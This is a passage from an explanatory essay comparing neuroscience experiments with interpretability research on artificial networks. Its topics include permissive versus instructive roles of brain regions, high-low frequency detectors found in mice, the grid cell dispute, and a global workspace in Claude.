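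The birds had not practised in between, so they had not relearned the song with another part of the brain. To find out what happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where the operation removed over 80% of Nif, HVC's background activity dropped sharply and recovered over the following hours. Much of the early singing was distorted. By the second day, both the song and the average pattern of activity in HVC had returned to their earlier form.

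Otchy and colleagues explain this with a model in which HVC is a chain of neuron groups, each setting off the next. Without input from Nif, many cells can't reach the firing threshold, so the signal slows down or stops partway along the chain. Cells can adjust their own excitability when their activity drops, and in the model this restores the chain. Birds with a damaged Nif sang more slowly and broke off more often at first, as the model predicted, although the researchers couldn't rule out other mechanisms.

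On this account, HVC needs Nif's input to work normally at that moment, but the song isn't stored in Nif. The paper calls this role permissive, as opposed to an instructive role, in which a region supplies information that the behaviour needs. Silencing Nif can't show which of these roles it plays.

The researchers found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, they came across it by accident, after an injection damaged one rat's motor cortex. Ölveczky, who led the work, decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly, although temporarily silencing a much smaller area had ruined its performance. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even when the light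 was too weak to move a resting rat's paw. Earlier work had shown that rats need the motor cortex to learn this task, which an experiment on fully trained animals would not show.

Permanent damage can also mislead researchers, because another region may take over the lost function. *Methods matter* describes two areas of the primate brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only temporary problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. Someone who tested them separately might conclude that neither was important.

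Hu and colleagues compare the finches with language models in which later parts compensate for a deleted attention head. The two cases are similar but differ in two important ways. First, a finch's cells change over hours and days, whereas a language model's weights stay the same, so the model compensates only within a single run and stops when the investigator restores the head. Second, an investigator can measure the head's direct effect alone by fixing the later activations at their original values, but nobody can hold HVC fixed in a finch while silencing Nif.

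The errors also tend to go in opposite directions. Compensation makes a deleted head look less important than it is, whereas silencing Nif made it look more important.

*Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes another experiment on finches, in which researchers permanently blocked inhibitory neurons in HVC. The song came back even though the original neural activity only partly did. As with the stomach rhythm, more than one pattern of activity seems able to produce the song, so a full description of one pattern may include details that the song doesn't need.

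Researchers can use a circuit's recovery as evidence if they choose their interventions well. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to remember, during a delay, which movement to make. Silencing the relevant area on one side of the brain disturbed its activity, but the activity recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When the researchers silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover by the end of the delay. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and help restore the other, which no single deletion would have revealed.

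### What biologists have in their favour

Biologists can find the same parts in different individuals. A neuron that promotes backward crawling in one worm has a counterpart with the same name and position in every other worm. The male fly's neurons fall into 11,710 types that researchers can identify from one fly to another. Units in two language models trained from different random starts don't match up this way, so unit 447 in one is unrelated to unit 447 in the other.

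Genes make these types easy to work with. Breeders have produced fly strains in which a particular type of neuron, and few others, makes a light-sensitive protein. One collection covers 138 types in the fly's main feeding area, and Shiu and colleagues used it to test 106 types. Biologists can therefore reuse labels for cells without first working out what each cell represents. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders would like similarly reusable labels, but two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn mostly different features.

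Genetic labels also make comparisons between animals more precise. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that just under 5% of neurons in the male fly's brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes, and many of these use two genes already known to determine sex. Most sensory and motor neurons are the same in both sexes. The differences are concentrated in areas that control decisions and behaviour, and they affect the wiring of 12% of the male brain's neurons. Researchers looking for the causes of male behaviour can therefore start with a small set of neurons.

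Anatomy can also suggest what a circuit does. Mineault gives the example of the fly's internal compass, a physical ring of neurons. A patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and the neurons' position gave biologists a hypothesis they could test. The addition network also represents numbers on circles, but the arrangement of its neurons doesn't show this, and researchers found the circles only after a Fourier transform. Position can also mislead, as it did when the regions of a microprocessor showed brain-like rhythms.

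Animals have natural behaviours with a clear use. A finch sings to attract a mate, and a hungry fly extends its proboscis towards sugar. Evolution has shaped circuits for these tasks, so a biologist has some reason to expect a dedicated pathway from taste to movement. A language model learned one general task, predicting text, so researchers have to decide which of its abilities count as separate behaviours.

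### Behaviours that may not come apart

These advantages help most with circuits that are specialised and similar in every animal. Ölveczky discusses the harder cases in *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, October 2026). Early in Ölveczky's career, studies of motion detection in the retina and of song in finches had produced the kind of explanation mechanistic scientists hope for. Signals passed from one kind of cell to the next, and a complicated computation turned out to be a series of simple ones that the cells' properties and connections explained.

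Ölveczky writes that many complex behaviours have "stubbornly resisted mechanistic explanations", and argues that explaining them will require new approaches and perhaps a new idea of what understanding means. When a behaviour depends on a system distributed across the brain, researchers may have to accept the system's complexity instead of trying to divide it into components with separate functions.

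Missing data is only part of the difficulty. The experiments on finches and rats show that a region can affect a behaviour without containing any part of the procedure for it, so identifying the regions that matter doesn't identify the steps. Still, past failures to divide a behaviour into parts are weak evidence that it can't be done. Biologists don't know the strengths of most connections in the cortex, record only some of its cells, and often don't know which neuromodulators are acting, so they could easily miss a modular mechanism.

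Artificial networks can help separate these explanations because researchers have complete access to them, so missing measurements can't explain a failure to understand one. Researchers could explain line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the computation is spread across many attention heads, but the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama had too many connections to interpret. Ölveczky's difficulty can therefore arise even with complete access, though better ways of grouping neurons might still reveal simpler parts.

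## Do findings in artificial networks tell us anything about brains?

If a network and a brain solve the same task, a mechanism found in the network gives neuroscientists a hypothesis about the brain, often a more specific one than they would have reached from recordings alone. But a task can have several solutions, as even XOR does, so the hypothesis needs evidence from the brain itself.

The usual evidence is matching activity. Researchers give the network and the animal the same inputs, then use linear regression to predict each cell's response as a weighted sum of the network's activations. Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on, and an electrode picks up a cell that fires in just those cases. If $y$ is the cell's response, the two XOR networks described earlier give

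$$y=h_1-2h_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=h_3+h_4$$

Both networks fit the cell perfectly, although one counts the lights and the other detects differences between them. Recording from another cell might help distinguish them. A cell that counted lights would respond with 0, 1, 1 and 2 to the four combinations. No weighted sum of $h_3$ and $h_4$ can produce those responses, even with a constant added, because $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both zero whether no lights are on or two.

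An intervention would provide even better evidence. If the animal counts, silencing the cell that corresponds to $h_2$ should make it press the lever when both lights are on. An animal that detects differences has no such cell. Evidence that distinguishes rival mechanisms is much rarer than evidence of matching activity.

### A detector found in a network and then in mice

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons that the Circuits group was surprised to find in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. They respond to fine detail on one side and a coarse or smooth pattern on the other. This often happens when an object is in focus against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head.

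The weights show how the network builds these detectors. In the previous layer, one group of neurons responds to fine textures and another to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. The fine group excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the coarse group does the reverse. Rotating this arrangement gives detectors for every orientation. The next layer uses them mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons with the strongest connections from them, eight detect boundaries of some kind. The researchers found similar detectors in three other networks, always about 30% of the way through the layers.

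Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while filming thousands of cells in the first visual area of the cortex. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's response to any image. The network's predictions for photographs outside its training set had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after a correction for noise.

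The researchers then used the network to design images. For each cell, they looked for 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but that the network predicted would each produce at least 85% of the response to the cell's best image. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice. Across the 500 cells tested, the images produced an average of 75% of the response to the best image, not far below the prediction.

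The images showed that many cells divide their part of the visual field in two. In one part, the cell prefers a particular pattern in a fixed position, and in the other it responds to almost any piece of a preferred texture. Images built from this description produced 86% of the response to the original 20 images, while images built as if the whole area were texture produced 31%. In about 77% of cells, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part.

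Ding and colleagues also replaced the objects and backgrounds in bird photographs with striped patterns and ran the fitted network on the resulting images. Of the modelled cells, 99% responded most strongly to an image containing a boundary, whereas most simulated textbook cells responded most strongly to a single pattern of stripes.

Ding and colleagues point out the close parallel with the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. The parallel is more convincing because they used the recordings to work out what to look for, instead of searching for a known feature. But it only concerns how the cells respond. If their wiring also matches InceptionV1's circuit, a two-part cell in a mouse should get its excitation from cells that prefer fine textures on one side of its receptive field and from cells that prefer coarse textures on the other.

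Nobody has yet tested this prediction. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of cells in the MICrONS map and found that cells tend to tolerate more variation in the image than the cells that excite them. On a scale where simulated simple cells score about 0 and complex cells about 1, the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for nearby pairs without a connection. This small difference fits the idea that cells combine simpler inputs, but it doesn't show whether fine and coarse patterns have separate inputs. The sample also had only 19 input cells. Researchers should be able to test the prediction as they trace more of the map.

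The resemblance might also come more from the images than from a similarity between networks and brains. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) discusses a hypothesis that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same representations, because only one set of representations fits a thorough sample of reality. If brains also converge on them, we can infer from a shared detector that boundaries between fine and coarse textures are useful for seeing, but not how each system computes those boundaries.

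Brains and networks don't always converge. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports on a brain-imaging study in which language models organised the meanings of sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" quite differently from people.

### Rats that solve one task in different ways

A trained network can also make one solution look like the only one. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the same sounds can require opposite choices. A rat hears 1.3 seconds of randomly timed pulses, each from the left or the right and either high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials, it has to turn towards the side with more pulses. In others, it has to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. Evidence about the irrelevant property still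 reaches the rat's frontal cortex, as it does in monkeys doing a similar visual task, so the brain must stop that evidence from affecting the choice.

The analysis treats the evidence so far as a position on a line, which stays where it is between pulses. A pulse pushes the cells' combined activity in some direction $\mathbf i$, often partly off the line, and the activity then settles back onto it. The final movement along the line is $\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i$, where the selection vector $\mathbf s$ gives the lasting effect of a push in each direction. This movement has to be larger when the evidence is relevant. The difference between the two contexts is

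$$\Delta(\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i)=\bar{\mathbf s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf i+\Delta\mathbf s\cdot\bar{\mathbf i}$$

where $\Delta$ means a difference between contexts and a bar means their average. Either the input changes with context or the circuit's own dynamics do, and an input can change along the line or off it. That leaves three pure solutions. In these made-up examples, the first number in each pair is along the line and the second is off it:

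| What the context changes | Push when relevant, irrelevant | Selection vector when relevant, irrelevant | Difference on the line at once | Difference after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input along the line | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input off the line | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| The circuit's dynamics | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Every circuit that fits the line model and solves the task is one of these or a mixture.

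Mante and colleagues had trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them at each step, to do the monkeys' version of the task. Those networks solved it by changing their dynamics, and their activity looked like the monkeys', so a change in dynamics became the leading hypothesis for the brain. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from random starts and found that most of them again clustered near that solution. They then used the equation to engineer networks with any mixture they chose. These networks also did the task, and in the standard analysis their activity looked just as much like the animals'. So the earlier match was no reason to prefer the trained networks' solution to the others.

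Timing gives a better test, because only a change along the line makes a pulse's effect differ between contexts immediately. Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 cells in seven rats and estimated how quickly the effect of a pulse came to depend on context. This speed varied widely between rats, and some rats used a faster solution for one property of the sound than for the other.

The theory also links this speed to behaviour. If the difference between relevant and irrelevant pulses takes time to develop, a pulse just before the choice should have a similar effect whether or not it is relevant. With a faster solution, their effects should differ right up to the choice. As the theory predicts, the neural and behavioural measures were negatively correlated (−0.73). The researchers used early pulses for one measure and late pulses for the other, so shared noise could not have produced the correlation.

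That is good support for the framework, though it rests on only 14 data points, two for each rat. The test also can't distinguish a change of input off the line from a change in the circuit's dynamics, since both rows of the table start at 0 and end at 1. The researchers got the idea for one possible mechanism from the trained networks, but they needed the mathematics to find the others.

### The dispute over grid cells

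Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain, fire whenever the animal reaches any point of a triangular lattice that covers the floor. They seem to help with path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several groups trained artificial networks to do this and reported that grid-like units appeared. If training on path integration produces grid cells, that would help explain why animals have them.

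In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued that the researchers' modelling choices had produced the grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks of various designs. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Yet few had any grid-like units, even though one was enough to count and the search concentrated on settings that had worked before.

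Whether grids developed depended on the form in which the network had to output its position. Networks that output coordinates, or whose output units each had a simple bump of activity around a preferred place, did not develop grids. Grids appeared only when a ring of suppression surrounded the bump, and only for certain shapes of ring. The output units are meant to represent place cells, which fire at particular places, but real place cells have no such ring. The areas where they fire also vary in size, and many cells have several preferred places. When the researchers gave the output units this variety, the networks still tracked their position but the grids disappeared.

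A simplified calculation in one dimension shows why the ring matters. An output's profile is a narrow bump minus a wider one:

$$f(x)=\alpha_E\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma_E^2}-\alpha_I\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

Training tends to amplify the waves that are strongest in this profile. Up to a constant, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency $k$ is

$$\tilde f(k)=\alpha_E\sigma_E\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-\alpha_I\sigma_I\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

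Without the second term, the peak is at $k=0$, which is uniform activity with no pattern. With heights of 1 and ¼ and widths of 1 and 2, the peak moves to about $k=0.68$, so the pattern repeats every 9.2 units. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. The grid spacing in the trained networks also followed the width the researchers chose for the outputs, so it can't count as a prediction about the brain. The networks almost always had one grid spacing, whereas an animal has several, each roughly 1.4 times the last.

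Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that all this agreed with their earlier theory, because hexagonal grids appear robustly when, and only when, the theory predicts them. A fuller account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, explains the hexagonal pattern partly by the requirement that firing rates not be negative. It also reports that trained networks fit recordings significantly better than hand-designed models.

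The reply shows that the grids are not arbitrary, but it does not support the idea that path integration alone produces them, because thousands of networks did the task without grids. The two sides still disagree about robustness. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 1,086 networks with outputs for which the theory allows grids. Only one did better than networks with the outputs used in the earlier studies, and two with the same settings but different random starts did not. In their 2023 rejoinder, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues maintained that networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them separately. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), grids would have been very unlikely to appear if researchers had not already known about them.

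The dispute also produced an example of networks that predict neural activity well without closely reproducing the cells involved. Another group reported that some of these networks predict recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice do. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that such networks have few grid-like units and only one grid spacing. They suspect that the networks score well partly because their activity contains many independent patterns, which give the regression more to combine. Across the designs they compared, networks with more patterns did score higher. They call this evidence preliminary, although two other groups found a similar relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

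### Comparing the brain's workspace with Claude's

Ideas about brains can also guide research on artificial networks. Global workspace theory led Gurnee and colleagues to look for the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a 2026 commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, accept the main parallels: the model can report the J-space's contents and use them in many tasks, the J-space has limited capacity and wide connections, and routine processing continues without it.

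Among these parallels, the ability to report is weaker evidence than the role the same representations play in silent reasoning, because reportability was built into the J-lens. Dehaene and Naccache also find it striking that the workspace emerged from training without anyone designing it. They suggest that brains and networks may converge on a workspace because flexible reasoning needs one.

One difference Dehaene and Naccache stress is ignition. When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. Activity from a stimulus below the threshold soon dies out. Right at the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes doesn't. To look for this in a model that accepts images, they propose showing it a picture at gradually increasing contrast. Early layers should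 respond more and more strongly, while the J-space should switch on abruptly. They would then present pictures exactly at the threshold and check whether the outcomes fall into two clusters. The pictures would need slightly different noise, because a transformer gives essentially the same activations for the same input.

In one experiment, Sonnet's activations settled on one of two blended countries. The model's arithmetic performance also fell moderately when it had to hold a concept in mind at the same time. These findings partly answer the question, since both suggest competition for limited capacity, but the limits are not necessarily the same as in humans.

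Recurrence is a larger difference. Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that successive layers may partly substitute for time, and that the model's output feeds back into it as text. But the model has no activity between inputs, so it has nothing like the resting brain activity that changes under anaesthesia.

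They also suggested tests from research on humans, and Gurnee and colleagues had tried versions of some of them before the commentary was finished:

- **Bridging a gap.** People need awareness to learn that one event predicts another if there is a delay between them. In the model's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", with other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction across longer gaps but not when the words were adjacent.
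- **Holding back an answer.** The model reads about croissants and the Louvre, then has to name either the country implied or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected naming it, but made the model fail to avoid it about five times as often.

Dehaene and Naccache compare the failure to hold back an answer with the role of the prefrontal cortex in suppressing habitual responses. Similar effects from damage are better evidence than similar activity, but they still concern what the workspace does rather than how it is built. The theory predicts that the brain has special workspace cells with long connections, while the J-space consists of directions shared by ordinary neurons. Neuroscientists could test whether recordings from the prefrontal cortex show dedicated cells or overlapping directions. Dehaene and Naccache expect evolution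 to have favoured dedicated cells, though they mention recent recordings that hint at overlap.

### Networks fitted to the brain itself

Ding and colleagues trained their network to reproduce a brain's responses, which was not the purpose of the navigation networks or Claude. Researchers can use such a model, often called a digital twin, to run experiments that would take too long with an animal. For example, Ding and colleagues screened 41 million pieces of photographs on their model and then needed to show the mice only a small number of images.

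But complete access to the twin doesn't give researchers complete access to the mouse's brain, because nothing in the twin's training requires the three convolutional layers in the shared part of the network to correspond to stages between the eye and the cortex. In *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) distinguish two kinds of interpretability. AI researchers want to know how a model's parts contribute to its output. Neuroscientists also need to know which parts correspond to something in the brain, and a feature with no counterpart there remains uninterpretable to them.

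Critics say that neural network models of the brain replace one black box with another. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, replies that whether something is a black box depends on the question we are asking. We know the exact function a network computes, so if we still feel that something is missing, we should say what we want explained.

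*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* fitted networks of one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted choices better than classical cognitive models and as well as larger networks, while remaining simple enough for researchers to work out the strategy. That strategy is a hypothesis about how the animal or person chooses, but it doesn't identify which cells are responsible.

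The newest models are far larger. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models trained on vast amounts of brain data will keep improving, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or started building such models in 2026. On 11 November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity well also helps explain it, and whether an explanation must include the body.

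The two-part cells in mice show that a predictive model can help explain what cells respond to. Researchers found these cells by experimenting on a fitted network, described them in understandable terms, and confirmed the description in the animals. Without such work, it can be unclear what a good prediction means. Mesgarani (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, examined why three speech models predict activity recorded inside people's skulls as they listened to a podcast. Familiar features such as sound frequencies, phonemes and grammar accounted for most of the models' predictive accuracy. The models also captured some aspects of meaning that simpler features could not explain, and larger models captured more.

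Models can also differ even when they predict brain activity equally well. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict the activity of cells in monkeys' visual cortex equally well. Researchers used each model to create images intended to control precisely how strongly the cells fired, then recorded the cells while monkeys viewed the images. The models differed in how well their images controlled the firing.
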